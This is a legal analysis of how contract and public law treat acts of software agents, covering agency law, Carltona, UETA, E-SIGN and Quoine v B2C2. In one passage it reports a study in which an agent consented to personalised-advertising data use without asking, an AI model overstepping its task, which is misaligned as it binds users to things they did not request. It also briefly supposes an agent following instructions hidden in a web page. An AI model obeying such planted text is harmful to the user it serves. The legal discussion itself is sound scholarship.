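# When the law lets software agents create binding records and official acts

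## Binding records, official acts and who answers for them

Many contracts and government decisions now take legal effect before any person has looked at them. When a web shop's computer accepts an order, the shop owes the customer the goods. When a tax authority's computer finds no return on file after the deadline and sends a penalty notice, the taxpayer owes the penalty. The order falls under contract law and the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. The penalty falls under public law, which sets out what officials may do and how courts check them.

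The shop's acceptance is a binding record, meaning an electronic record that changes someone's legal rights or duties. Orders and land register entries are other examples. The late-filing penalty is an official act, meaning an exercise of public power with legal effect, as are tax assessments, licences and refusals of benefit. A penalty notice is usually an electronic record too, so the categories overlap, but the source of the power differs. A shopkeeper can sell by machine without anyone's permission, whereas a tax official has only the powers that the law confers. A penalty that the official had no power to impose in that way may be void.

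### Agreement, agents and authority

Common-law courts, those of England and of countries whose law descends from England's, use an objective test to decide whether a contract exists. They look at what each side said and did, and ask what a reasonable person on the other side would have taken it to mean. Private thoughts mostly do not count, so a person can be bound by a contract they did not mean to make. In the standard English case, Smith v Hughes (1871), a racehorse trainer inspected a sample of oats, agreed to buy the oats, and then found that they were new, not old as he had believed. The judges thought that a buyer's own mistake of that kind does not undo a sale.

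The test suits the web shop well. Nobody at the shop thought about the three o'clock order, but the confirmation counts as the shop's acceptance because a reasonable customer would take it as one. However, a customer who knows that the shop cannot have meant the terms on the screen generally cannot hold the shop to them. Applying this limit requires finding out what somebody knew, which is awkward when both sides use programs.

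Somebody must still be the party to the contract, so courts need to link the words to a person. When a merchant signs with a pen or sends a price by fax, the pen and the fax machine are tools, and the merchant has made the statement. A messenger delivers another person's finished statement and has no say in its content. An agent, in law, is a person who can help decide the content, for example by choosing a supplier and negotiating terms, and can sign the contract. The principal, who appointed the agent, becomes the party to the deal.

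The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship to which both sides consent. Under the definition, which Kolt (2025) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, the agent agrees to do so, and the relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty. Software does not consent in that sense, and it has no money to cover losses from a bad bargain. American statutes call a program that acts or responds without a person's review an "electronic agent", but the term does not make the program an agent in this older sense.

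Scholars disagree about how much agency law can still contribute. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, hold that AI agents are "fundamentally software" and that lawyers should not apply agency law to them directly. They would instead use it to specify which harms to avoid, and leave much of the prevention to engineers. Kolt uses agency law to describe what can go wrong, but doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) will work on agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret.

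Authority is the part of agency law that matters most for software. Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent, either expressly or by implication from the job. It ends where the agent could no longer reasonably believe that the principal wanted the act. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. Suppose a wine merchant tells a new buyer to spend no more than £5,000 on any order, but the buyer signs for £8,000 with a supplier who does not know about the limit and has sold to the merchant's buyers on that scale for years. The buyer had no actual authority to place the order, but the merchant will very likely have to pay because it put the buyer in a post that ordinarily carries that power. The merchant can then claim against the buyer for disobeying.

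When software takes the buyer's place, the limits of its authority can be unclear. Kolt takes the example of a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 to invest and the goal of earning $1 million within months through some online retail platform. The instruction does not settle whether the agent may use any platform, or whether and how often it must come back to the user for consent. Actual authority depends on what an agent reasonably believed, so a court would have to decide what that means for a program, or else ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the instruction. Apparent authority carries over more easily because it depends on the principal's conduct and the outsider's belief, and the principal and the outsider can still be people. The merchant's claim against the disobedient buyer does not carry over, so any reimbursement for the principal would have to come from another person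 or company, perhaps the one that made the software.

### Powers that an official may not pass on

Public law presumes against delegation, whereas a merchant may appoint almost anyone to buy wine. *Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) explains that when Parliament gives a power to an official or public body, that official or body must exercise it and may not hand it to someone Parliament did not choose without permission, which a statute may give expressly or by implication. Lawyers call handing on the power subdelegation. *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture by Lord Sales, a serving justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains the reason for the rule: if the designated person does not in fact take the decision, that person can also shed responsibility for it. American courts apply a related rule to federal agencies.

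An official can break the rule even while signing every paper. Casale cites the Lavender case, in which the British housing minister had a policy of refusing planning permission whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge held that the housing minister had not really made the decision. The same complaint could be made against an official who approves whatever software recommends. The concern is realistic, because in an experiment that Casale also cites, people were right 97 per cent of the time without automated advice and 59 per cent of the time with faulty automated advice.

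Taken literally, the presumption would stop government from working, because statutes confer thousands of powers on "the minister" or "the Secretary of State". The English Court of Appeal dealt with this in Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943). Wartime regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition property, and an assistant secretary in the ministry decided to take over a factory. The company objected that a commissioner should have decided in person, but the court disagreed. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one, so departments act through responsible officials, whose decisions are constitutionally the minister's own. This is acceptable because the minister answers to Parliament for what the officials do, and would also have to answer there for giving an important matter to someone too junior.

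In the Supreme Court case *R v Secretary of State for Justice* (2015), known as Bourgass, Lord Reed restated the Carltona principle. He wrote that it is not agency in the private-law sense, and not strictly delegation either, since a delegate would normally exercise the power in the delegate's own name. The prison rules allowed a governor to segregate a prisoner for up to 72 hours, after which the Secretary of State had to authorise any extension. In practice, managers inside the prison authorised the extensions, and the government argued that under Carltona their decisions were the Secretary of State's. The court held that the principle did not apply, because prison governors hold an independent statutory office, with powers that the rules keep separate from the minister's. Lord Reed said that where a minister has no authority to direct an office-holder, the minister is not constitutionally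 responsible for what the office-holder does, so the reason for the principle is missing.

A statute can also exclude the principle. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)*, Lord Kerr (2020) relied on the framework of the legislation, its wording and the gravity of the consequences to conclude that the Secretary of State personally had to consider a 1973 order for detention without trial. A junior minister had signed the order, so it was invalid. In 2023, however, Parliament passed two sections designed to reverse the ruling retrospectively, as Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams* recounts.

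### Whether a minister can answer for a machine

Lord Sales says only that nobody can assume a computer system could act for a minister as the assistant secretary did in 1943. He adds that a statute allowing delegation to a human decision-maker does not necessarily allow delegation to a machine. The difficulty is that, in Lord Greene's reasoning, the minister selects experienced officials, gives them important duties and explains their conduct in Parliament. A program is not an official and cannot account to the minister for what it did. Bateman (2019) argues more broadly in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* that public law by default places responsibility for statutory powers on a human being, and that lawyers should be sceptical of automating those powers until the automation meets the law's existing standards.

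Casale disagrees, arguing that Carltona can apply to machine learning because the public authority stays accountable for a decision it has outsourced to a system. The principle's limits would then apply too, so grave decisions might have to stay with a person. The requirement of suitable seniority would become a requirement that the system be good enough for the task, and a system from a private vendor would call for a close look at who is accountable to whom. The approach is attractive partly for a practical reason, since a court can ask whether the minister should have handed the decision over at all, without tracing what went on inside the model.

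Two American scholars, Coglianese and Lehr, had argued instead that courts were unlikely to treat the use of an algorithm as delegation, because machines have no self-interest, officials keep control over the algorithm's goals, and algorithms mostly work like measuring instruments. Casale replies that a learning system picks up correlations nobody specified and so goes beyond its instructions. This is a fair answer to the points about control and measuring instruments, but it does little to address the point about self-interest, because a system that pursues its objective badly has not acquired interests of its own.

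Casale's argument also has a gap, because an authority can be answerable for a system without having the power to make decisions with it. In an earlier lecture, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024) suggested several ways for courts to hold an authority responsible for its system's output, including an analogy with duties of care that a public body cannot escape by hiring a contractor. These methods settle who is responsible, but not whether the statute allowed the authority to decide that way, which Lord Sales treats as the first question any public body should ask itself.

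English law has no general answer yet on whether an automated system can lawfully be used to discharge a particular statutory function. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, described the question as unanswered in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) and took on a project to address it. If Butler is right, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, that the rule against delegation has already become permissive, a court would have some room to find such use lawful.

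### Written conditions and written goals

Much depends on the type of software. In a rule-based program, a person wrote the condition that triggers the act. The penalty system, for example, might issue a notice for the fixed sum if no return has arrived by midnight on the deadline and the file shows no exemption. Anyone with the rule and the taxpayer's file can predict what the computer will do. If the notice is wrong, either the rule or the data was wrong or the computer malfunctioned, and an investigator can usually find out which.

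An LLM agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, to choose and carry out steps towards a goal. Here a person wrote the goal in ordinary language and gave the software access to tools such as an order system or an email account. The model's input, called its context, contains the goal, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. The model uses patterns learned in training to compute how probable each possible next fragment of text is. The software then picks one, usually with an element of chance, in a step called sampling. Repeating this produces a message or a command to a tool, such as one to accept an order at £60. The surrounding software carries out the command, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

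So the act comes from training, context and sampling together. If a customer words an email differently, the agent may act differently, and the same email may produce different acts on two runs. Suppose the web shop replaces its rule ("accept if the item is in stock and the card clears") with a goal ("clear the winter stock and keep customers happy"), and the agent sells a coat at half price. The discount is an unspecified act because, although the shop set the agent running, no person programmed, ordered or approved that discount. Desai and Riedl imagine a similar mishap.

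The contrast is not absolute. As Desai and Riedl stress, an agent reaches the outside world through APIs, the defined channels by which one program sends requests to another, and a fixed rule in that channel can block any sale below £80. A deployer can therefore set the range of acts open to the agent without having chosen any one of them.

Three roles recur with such software, and one party may fill more than one. The developer makes the model or the product. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts it to work, such as the shop or the tax authority. The user gives it a task, but "user" can describe people on opposite sides of a bargain. A traveller who tells an agent to book two weeks in Bora Bora, another of Desai and Riedl's examples, is a user for whom the agent acts. A customer who types a question to the shop's agent is also a user, but that agent acts for the shop. A taxpayer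 who receives a penalty notice may have none of these roles and still have to pay.

Each case or statute involves two questions: whether the act has legal effect, and who is responsible for it. Someone can be responsible for an act that has no legal effect. A court may find that no contract was formed and still order the shop to compensate a customer whom its software misled. Similarly, everyone may accept that a tax authority is responsible for its computer, but the notice may still be invalid because nobody with the power to decide made a decision.

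## The American electronic-agent statutes of 1999 and 2000

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, so a uniform rule on electronic contracts needs many legislatures to agree. In 1999, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws produced a model statute for states to enact, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, or UETA, with official comments after its sections. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia. Congress passed a federal counterpart, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN, in June 2000.

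UETA has the narrow aim of stopping courts from refusing to enforce a deal merely because it is in electronic form. Its prefatory note says that it is "NOT a general contracting statute". It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, although a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. UETA leaves most other matters, including mistake and the terms of a contract, to existing law.

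### Programs that act without review

Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic ...", without review or action by an individual. The definition depends on whether a person looked at the transaction, not on how the program reached its result. The drafters' examples are an online bookseller whose machine takes and confirms orders, and a carmaker whose computer sends orders to a supplier's computer when the figures fall within pre-programmed limits.

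An LLM agent that buys shoes without asking first fits this definition. Because the definition includes "other automated means", the agent qualifies even if the numbers that a language model learns in training are not "statements or instructions", which is how UETA defines a computer program. If the agent stops and asks the user to approve the shoes, an individual has reviewed the purchase, and the approval works like an ordinary click on a "buy" button. The same product can therefore be an electronic agent for one purchase and not for the next, depending on its settings.

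The drafters wrote the statute on the assumption that a program stays within "the technical strictures of its preset programming", but added in the official comment that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They took their description of such programs, which would learn from experience, modify their own instructions and devise new ones, from Allen and Widdison's 1996 article *Can Computers Make Contracts?* The drafters wrote that courts could construe the definition of an electronic agent accordingly if such programs were developed.

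LLM agents partly match this forecast. An agent does not normally change its model's learned numbers during use, but it does devise its own steps and can write new code to carry them out. The definition clearly covers LLM agents, but the comment offers no guidance on whether the user should be responsible for everything such a program does. The comment's reason for holding the user of a tool responsible is that the tool has "no independent volition of its own". Proskauer points out that a sufficiently autonomous program would put that reason in doubt. A court could still keep the rule on the different ground that the user chose to deploy the program and benefits from its good bargains.

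### Attribution under section 9

Attribution is the legal rule that treats what software does as the act of a particular person. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". The drafters explained that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, so that the record is attributed to the person operating or programming the machine rather than to the machine. In one of their examples, a person programs a computer to order goods when it receives certain inventory figures, and the computer puts the person's name on the order.

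Gabriel (2000), a member of the drafting committee, describes section 9 as a modest rule in *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. Gabriel reads it as requiring only a causal connection between the person's acts and the creation or sending of the record. The person's intent matters to the record's legal effect, which the parties' agreement and other law determine separately. On this reading, when the web shop's LLM agent sold the coat at half price, the record of the sale was attributable to the shop because the shop had set the agent running. The shop can still dispute the record's legal effect.

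Causation is a loose test, however. The software company TinyFish describes in its newsletter a study in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent concluded that it also had to consent to the use of the user's data for personalised advertising, and did so without asking anyone. The user caused that consent in the sense that they started the agent, but they had asked only for a subscription.

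The drafters wrote that section 9 does not change existing rules of attribution, under which not everything that results from a person's conduct counts as that person's act. For example, a business can deny that an order was its own by showing that a hacker sent it, and the drafters expected evidence about security procedures to help settle such claims. Suppose a stranger hides instructions in a web page, and a user's LLM agent reads and follows them. The user started the agent, as in the inventory example, but a stranger supplied the instructions, as in the hacking case. Gabriel's causal test points towards attributing the agent's action to the user, but the existing rules might not, and section 9 contains no test for choosing between them.

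### What section 14 leaves open

Attributing a record to someone does not by itself establish a contract. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, for instance when the individual takes a step that they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal. The terms depend on "the substantive law applicable", meaning ordinary contract law and any special statutes that govern the transaction.

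The drafters wanted to defeat the argument that no contract exists because no human had any intention at the moment of formation. They wrote in the comment that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". A customer who bought the half-price coat can use section 14 if the shop objects that nobody there agreed to the discount. She must still show that the messages amounted to an offer and an acceptance, and the shop can still argue that she knew the price was a mistake.

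The prefatory note goes further than section 14. It describes machines' actions as ones that "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not anybody reviewed the transaction. Proskauer relies on this language in suggesting that responsibility defaults to the user. But the note is not part of the operative sections, and section 14 uses only the word "may". The two are easiest to reconcile if the note means that lack of human review does not excuse the user, not that every program output is a valid contract.

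Proskauer also sees a problem with the phrase "programing and use". A company that wrote its own ordering software in 1999 did both, so there was only one set of intentions to consider. With most LLM agents, the developer does the programming and somebody else uses the product. Their intentions would conflict if, for example, the developer built a shopping agent to favour a particular retailer even when its prices were worse. Proskauer doubts that a conflict of this size would shift liability for a purchase to the developer, but thinks a larger one might raise harder questions, particularly if a court refused to enforce the developer's terms of service. Those terms matter in practice because early agent products came with terms that disclaimed responsibility for the product's actions and required the user to cover any resulting claims.

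Unspecified acts raise a deeper problem about intention. The shop intended to sell coats through its agent, but no one formed an intention to sell this coat at this price when programming or using the agent. Section 14 does not settle whether the general intention is enough. The question may not matter under the objective test, since a customer who reasonably took the message as an offer can rely on it whatever the shop had in mind.

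### An order for 1,000 instead of 100

Section 10 of UETA covers errors and contains the act's one strong protection for individuals. The drafters illustrated it with an order for widgets. Suppose a woman who wants 100 widgets at $4 each types 1,000 into a seller's website, turning a $400 order into a $4,000 one.

In the first version, the site shows her a confirmation screen with the quantity and the total, and she clicks "confirm" without reading it. The special protection does not apply because the seller's electronic agent gave her an opportunity to correct the error. She must rely on the general law of mistake, which offers much less protection to someone who alone made the error.

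In the second version, the site accepts the order as soon as she presses "enter". She can now avoid the order, but only if she meets certain conditions when she learns of the error:

- She must promptly tell the seller about the error and that she did not intend to be bound by the order.
- She must take reasonable steps to return the widgets, or destroy them if the seller tells her to.
- She must not have used them or received any benefit from them.

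If she sells 300 of the widgets before complaining, she loses the right. If she had bought information instead, she would probably lose the right at once, because the drafters counted access alone as a benefit that cannot be returned. The seller cannot exclude the protection in its terms of service, but it can easily avoid the risk by adding a confirmation screen. The drafters wrote the rule partly to encourage sellers to add one.

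If a seller replaces its order form with an LLM agent, the agent might repeat the quantity back to one customer and not to another, so whether a customer had a chance to correct an error would depend on the conversation. A fixed confirmation step outside the model would give every customer that chance.

The protection is poorly suited to a buyer who uses her own LLM agent, because it covers only an error that she herself makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If she tells her agent to buy 100 widgets and it orders 1,000, she has made no error. If she mistakenly tells it to buy 1,000, she has made the error while dealing with her own agent, not the seller's. The drafters called an error by an electronic agent a "system error" and left it to the other parts of section 10.

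The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a broader view, suggesting that individuals may avoid purchases made by shopping agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. The best argument for this is that the agent may belong to the company that runs it, so a user who mistypes a request is dealing with another person's electronic agent. That argument could cover the user's typing mistake, but not a mistake by the agent itself. Even then, the seller would bear the loss from the cancelled order, although it had no control over whether the shopping agent asked the buyer for confirmation. That result is hard to reconcile with the drafters' aim of giving an incentive to the party that uses the agent.

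Another part of section 10 does cover machine errors. If the two sides have agreed on a security procedure and only one follows it, that side can avoid an erroneous record if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. For example, a buyer and a supplier might agree to check each order against a total that the buyer sends separately. If the buyer sends a total of 100 but her agent orders 1,000, and the supplier ships the goods without comparing the figures, she has a good case for avoiding the order. Businesses that trade regularly can make such agreements, but someone buying dog food online is unlikely to have one.

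Everyone else has to rely on the law of mistake. The drafters referred to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which lets a party who alone was mistaken escape a contract if the mistake was material and that party did not bear the risk of it. The party must also show either that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcement would be unconscionable. One of Proskauer's hypothetical users asks for "two boxes of 101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and gets 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. An order of that size from a household might well give a seller reason to suspect an error. But the seller can reply that anyone who lets an LLM agent shop unsupervised knows that it may misread a request, and has accepted that risk. If the seller also used a program, the court must first decide whose knowledge counts. The UN's later model law on automated contracting has a rule on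 unexpected actions, but UETA does not.

### The condition in E-SIGN

Under section 101(h) of E-SIGN, a court may not deny effect to a contract in interstate or foreign commerce "solely because" electronic agents helped to form it, so long as the action of each agent is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN defines an electronic agent almost exactly as UETA does, but adds that human review must be absent "at the time of the action or response". A program can therefore be an electronic agent even if a person wrote or approved its rules months earlier.

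Because of the word "solely" in section 101(h), a court can still refuse to enforce the contract for fraud, mistake or any other ordinary reason. *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 7001* (2011) also preserves other legal rights and obligations in general terms, except requirements that contracts or records be written, signed or on paper. The attribution condition requires the person enforcing the contract to find a rule outside E-SIGN that connects the program's action to the other party. According to TinyFish, a Senate report on the predecessor bill treated attribution as a matter for existing common-law principles.

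In most states, UETA takes precedence over E-SIGN, so a court would turn to UETA's section 9, which also leaves attribution to existing law. New York's electronic signature statute has no express provision for electronic agents, and Proskauer thinks a New York court might apply E-SIGN's provision or take guidance from UETA. Under either statute, the court would decide attribution under the common law.

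TinyFish plausibly explains why this caused so little trouble for 25 years. When a program does exactly what somebody specified, the person who wrote the instruction is the obvious one to hold to the result, and a court hardly needs a theory of attribution. A court does need one in cases like the half-price coat, where nobody specified exactly what the program did.

### Tool or agent

The common law offers two main candidates for such a theory. One treats the program as a tool, so its messages are the user's messages. The other borrows rules from agency law, so the user is responsible for what the program does within its authority.

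The Restatement (Third) of Agency takes the first view. In a comment, it classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, and says a malfunction has the same legal consequences as it would with any other instrumentality, even if nobody anticipated it. Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's sole reporter, or chief drafter, applies the same view to AI agents in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). According to Mik's largely approving review, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". On this view, software falls outside the Restatement's definition of agency because it is not a person.

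DeMott's strongest argument concerns the consequences of calling software an agent. Agency law treats a principal as having notice of facts its agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. Suppose a shop's LLM agent processes 10,000 customer emails, one of which mentions a dangerous fault in a heater. If the agent's knowledge counted as the shop's, the shop would be treated as knowing about the fault even though no employee had read the email. DeMott recognizes that such a rule could simplify litigation, since outsiders usually struggle to prove what a company knew. Mik urges caution because lawyers developed the doctrine for human minds, and it is hard to extract "knowledge" from a neural network or even to define it there.

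Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue for borrowing agency law in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They argue that a program can have authority to make contracts for its user without being a legal person, much as slaves under Roman law could make contracts that bound their masters. Their best argument is that agency law is fairer to users. A user whose program is treated only as a tool risks being liable for every erratic thing it does, whereas agency law gives courts a familiar way to limit that liability to acts within the program's actual or apparent authority.

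Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, report the claim that a program can bind the person behind it only if the law recognises the program as an agent. UETA is good evidence against this claim, because its drafters provided for machine-made contracts while insisting in the comments that the machine is a tool.

The two theories often lead to the same result. In another of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair for £250. Under the tool theory, the order is the user's, and the private limit is no defence against a seller who had no reason to know of it. Under the agency theory, the agent had no actual authority to spend so much, but a court could easily find apparent authority because the user gave it a working payment card.

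The theories give different results when the user has done little to make the supplier think the agent was authorised. Suppose a user gives an agent access to her email to sort her messages, and the agent accepts a supplier's offer of a one-year contract. On the tool theory, the supplier has received an acceptance from her address and can probably rely on it. On the agency theory, she can argue that she never authorised the agent to buy anything and never led the supplier to think she had. This helps users, and Chopra and White's approach looks better here if she is a consumer who could not have foreseen the problem. The supplier can reply that it could not see her instructions, whereas she could have let the agent read messages but not send them. The law of mistake would also protect her if the supplier had reason to know that something was wrong.

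DeMott would still keep some of agency law, under which someone who holds out a "non-person tool" to outsiders might be liable on principles similar to apparent authority. Mik thinks this is probably redundant, because the user of a tool is responsible anyway. He also doubts that it would work, because apparent authority requires the outsider to perceive both an agent and a principal behind it. A customer who deals with a shopping bot on Amazon's website is likely to think only of Amazon. When two AI agents deal with each other, there may be no human perception to examine.

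In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the idea that programs have no intentions. They worry that people could escape legal duties that depend on intention by having software act for them. They propose holding the people behind the software to objective standards of conduct, or treating the program as if it had intended the foreseeable results of its actions. According to TinyFish's summary of their position, this means that someone who deploys a contracting agent cannot use ignorance of what it did as a defence in contract law.

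That conclusion is sound, but the objective test already supports it without any fictional intention. The ascribed intention would matter more in areas such as fraud, where the legal question is what somebody actually meant. Desai and Riedl raise the different objection that importing agency law's picture of a human representative helps those who want to argue that software has achieved general intelligence or even consciousness. This is a reason to be careful with words, but it does not show that the borrowed rules would produce bad results. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, accepts that agency law lacks adequate tools for the hidden parties behind AI agents, but would rework it rather than abandon it.

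### Proposals since 2025

The body that drafted UETA, now called the Uniform Law Commission, had not publicly taken up the problem by spring 2026. Its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced seven new projects, on subjects including deed fraud, pet ownership after divorce and the acceptance of cash, but none on UETA. In April 2026, its *Study Committees* page listed a project on state governments' use of artificial intelligence, but none on electronic agents in contracts. Illinois kept the 1999 wording when it enacted its version of section 14, printed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated transaction* (2021).

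A California statute bars defendants from arguing that AI caused an alleged harm autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). The statute does not amend UETA, and it leaves open whether an agent's message formed a contract. US Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, which The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as a federal framework for consumer-facing agents.

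## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade

UETA leaves most machine errors to the law of mistake, which often depends on what one party knew about the other's error. When both parties trade by program, the people involved might know nothing about a deal until it is done. The courts of Singapore faced this problem in a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made late one night in 2017. Simon Thorley decided the case at the Singapore International Commercial Court in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). The Court of Appeal upheld most of his decision by four to one in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), and Chief Justice Menon wrote for the majority. As far as Menon knew, nobody had previously raised this kind of mistake in a case about algorithmic trading.

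### Trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran an exchange where users traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, a trader that constantly offers both to buy and to sell so that other users can always find someone to trade with. Quoine's chief technology officer estimated that it made about 98 per cent of the market-making trades. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place orders.

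On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but neglected to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody at Quoine noticed, because the alert for such failures was switched off. Over the next six days, the existing orders ran out.

Late on 19 April, the shortage of orders caused the exchange's software to calculate that two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, no longer had enough collateral for the ether they had borrowed from Quoine. The software automatically began buying ether at the best available price to repay the loans. Pulsar's purchases started at about 0.039 bitcoin per ether and used up Quoine's last orders at about 0.042. The next sellers were asking between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin. By 11.52 pm, the cheapest remaining offers came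 from B2C2, an English trading company, at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin.

B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software. The software normally calculated a price from the 20 best orders on the exchange, but without usable orders the calculation would fail and the program would stop. Boonen therefore made the software always add a "deep price" of his own to the list. For sales of ether, he first set this price close to infinity, then at the equivalent of about 50 bitcoin, and in June 2016 at 10 bitcoin. He wanted a price favourable enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted, but not so high that the exchange would reject the order.

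The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, so B2C2 sold at roughly 250 times the market price. It sold 309.2518 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate, for 3,092.517116 bitcoin. The Court of Appeal counted 13 trades and Thorley counted seven, but both gave the same totals. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange's software did not check whether customers could pay. The next day, Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the transfers, although its terms described a filled order as "irreversible". B2C2 sued for breach of contract and breach of trust.

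### When one side knows of the other's mistake

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, meaning a mistake by only one party to a contract. The trades were contracts between B2C2 and the two customers, so Quoine had to rely on its customers' mistake to excuse its own cancellation. The appeal judges assumed, without deciding, that it could.

Under the objective test, a mistaken party is normally bound by the bargain unless the other party knew of the mistake. In the leading Singapore case, Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com (2005), an employee accidentally changed the price of a laser printer on a website from $3,854 to $66. Before the company noticed, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. The buyers who sued lost because they knew the price was wrong.

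Singapore law has two versions of the doctrine. At common law, a contract is void, as if it had never existed, if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. A person who shuts their eyes to an obvious mistake counts as knowing. Under equity, a body of rules that judges developed to soften the common law, it is enough that the other party ought to have known of the mistake, provided they also behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, which means a court may set it aside but can refuse if doing so would harm an innocent third party. According to Menon, English authorities tend to doubt that the equitable version exists.

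At common law, the mistake must be about a term of the contract, not just the circumstances. The racehorse trainer in Smith v Hughes was wrong about the age of the oats, but the seller may not have promised old ones.

### From the price back to the programmer

Quoine asked Thorley to imagine B2C2 and the customers meeting in person on the floor of an exchange, and to ask whether they would have agreed to these prices. He refused, because the parties had chosen to trade without human involvement. Quoine also cited Chopra and White to argue that the software was its user's legal agent, and that the court should therefore look at what the programmer knew. Thorley declined to rule on the legal relationship between programs and the people who control them. He compared B2C2's software to a kitchen blender, which has no mind of its own, and held that the relevant knowledge was what the programmer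 knew when writing the program. As Oxford Law Blogs (2019) pointed out, he rejected the agency argument but still looked to the programmer's knowledge, which was the main thing Quoine wanted from it.

The majority in the Court of Appeal first considered how the contracts were formed. They relied on an English case in which insurers had to honour policies that software had issued without their knowledge. By analogy, B2C2 and the customers could make contracts without knowing that they had done so or on what terms. Clifford Chance's *legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) criticises the majority for deciding that the contracts were "made" when the parties set their programs running. That is a misreading, since Menon said the contracts were formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer. He did, however, look to an earlier time when assessing the parties' knowledge.

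Menon had to look back because nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades at 11.52 pm. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Menon reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer programmed it to do, so a court can work backwards from the output and ask why the programmer wanted it. He added that knowledge gained later also counts, up to the moment of the contract. If Boonen had learned on 15 April that Quoine's program had failed, and had left his own running to profit, the court could have held that against him.

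The legal scholars Low and Mik had objected to Thorley's approach, arguing that a programmer cannot know of a mistake that has not happened yet. Menon replied that the programmer need only have had a type of mistake in mind. In Menon's view, the court should ask whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

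On the evidence, Boonen had done neither. He wanted to keep his program running and protect B2C2 in a market with few orders, and he thought a trade at 10 bitcoin was unlikely. He had never considered what might happen to customers trading with borrowed money. Thorley called his choice of price opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed.

The majority also disagreed with Thorley's finding that the customers were mistaken about the price, which is a term of the contract. Menon held that the price was what the two programs had produced by working as designed, and that the customers had instead wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail. He accepted that this alone might defeat the common-law defence. A later court could therefore treat the programmer test as unnecessary to the ruling on that defence, although the test still mattered to the defence in equity.

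B2C2 won its contract claim but lost its trust claim on appeal because the judges found that Quoine had never intended to hold customers' bitcoin on trust.

### Lord Mance's reasonable trader

Lord Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that the common-law defence failed, but would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity. In his view, the court should ask whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened and the state of the market would have had to attribute the trades to a fundamental error. That test would not depend on what Boonen had foreseen in 2016.

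Lord Mance's best evidence was an email that Boonen sent to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". He took it to show that B2C2 recognised the error as soon as a person there saw the trades. The majority gave the email little weight because Boonen wrote it after the contracts were made. If anything, they thought it showed that Boonen had not planned to exploit such an error.

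Lord Mance mainly criticised the programmer test for excluding the circumstances of the deal. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, a buyer who knows the market will notice the mistake. Under the majority's test, Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, ten months before the trades, that every possible sale at 10 bitcoin would result from a mistake. Few claimants could prove this, because a programmer can nearly always say that freak market conditions might have justified the price.

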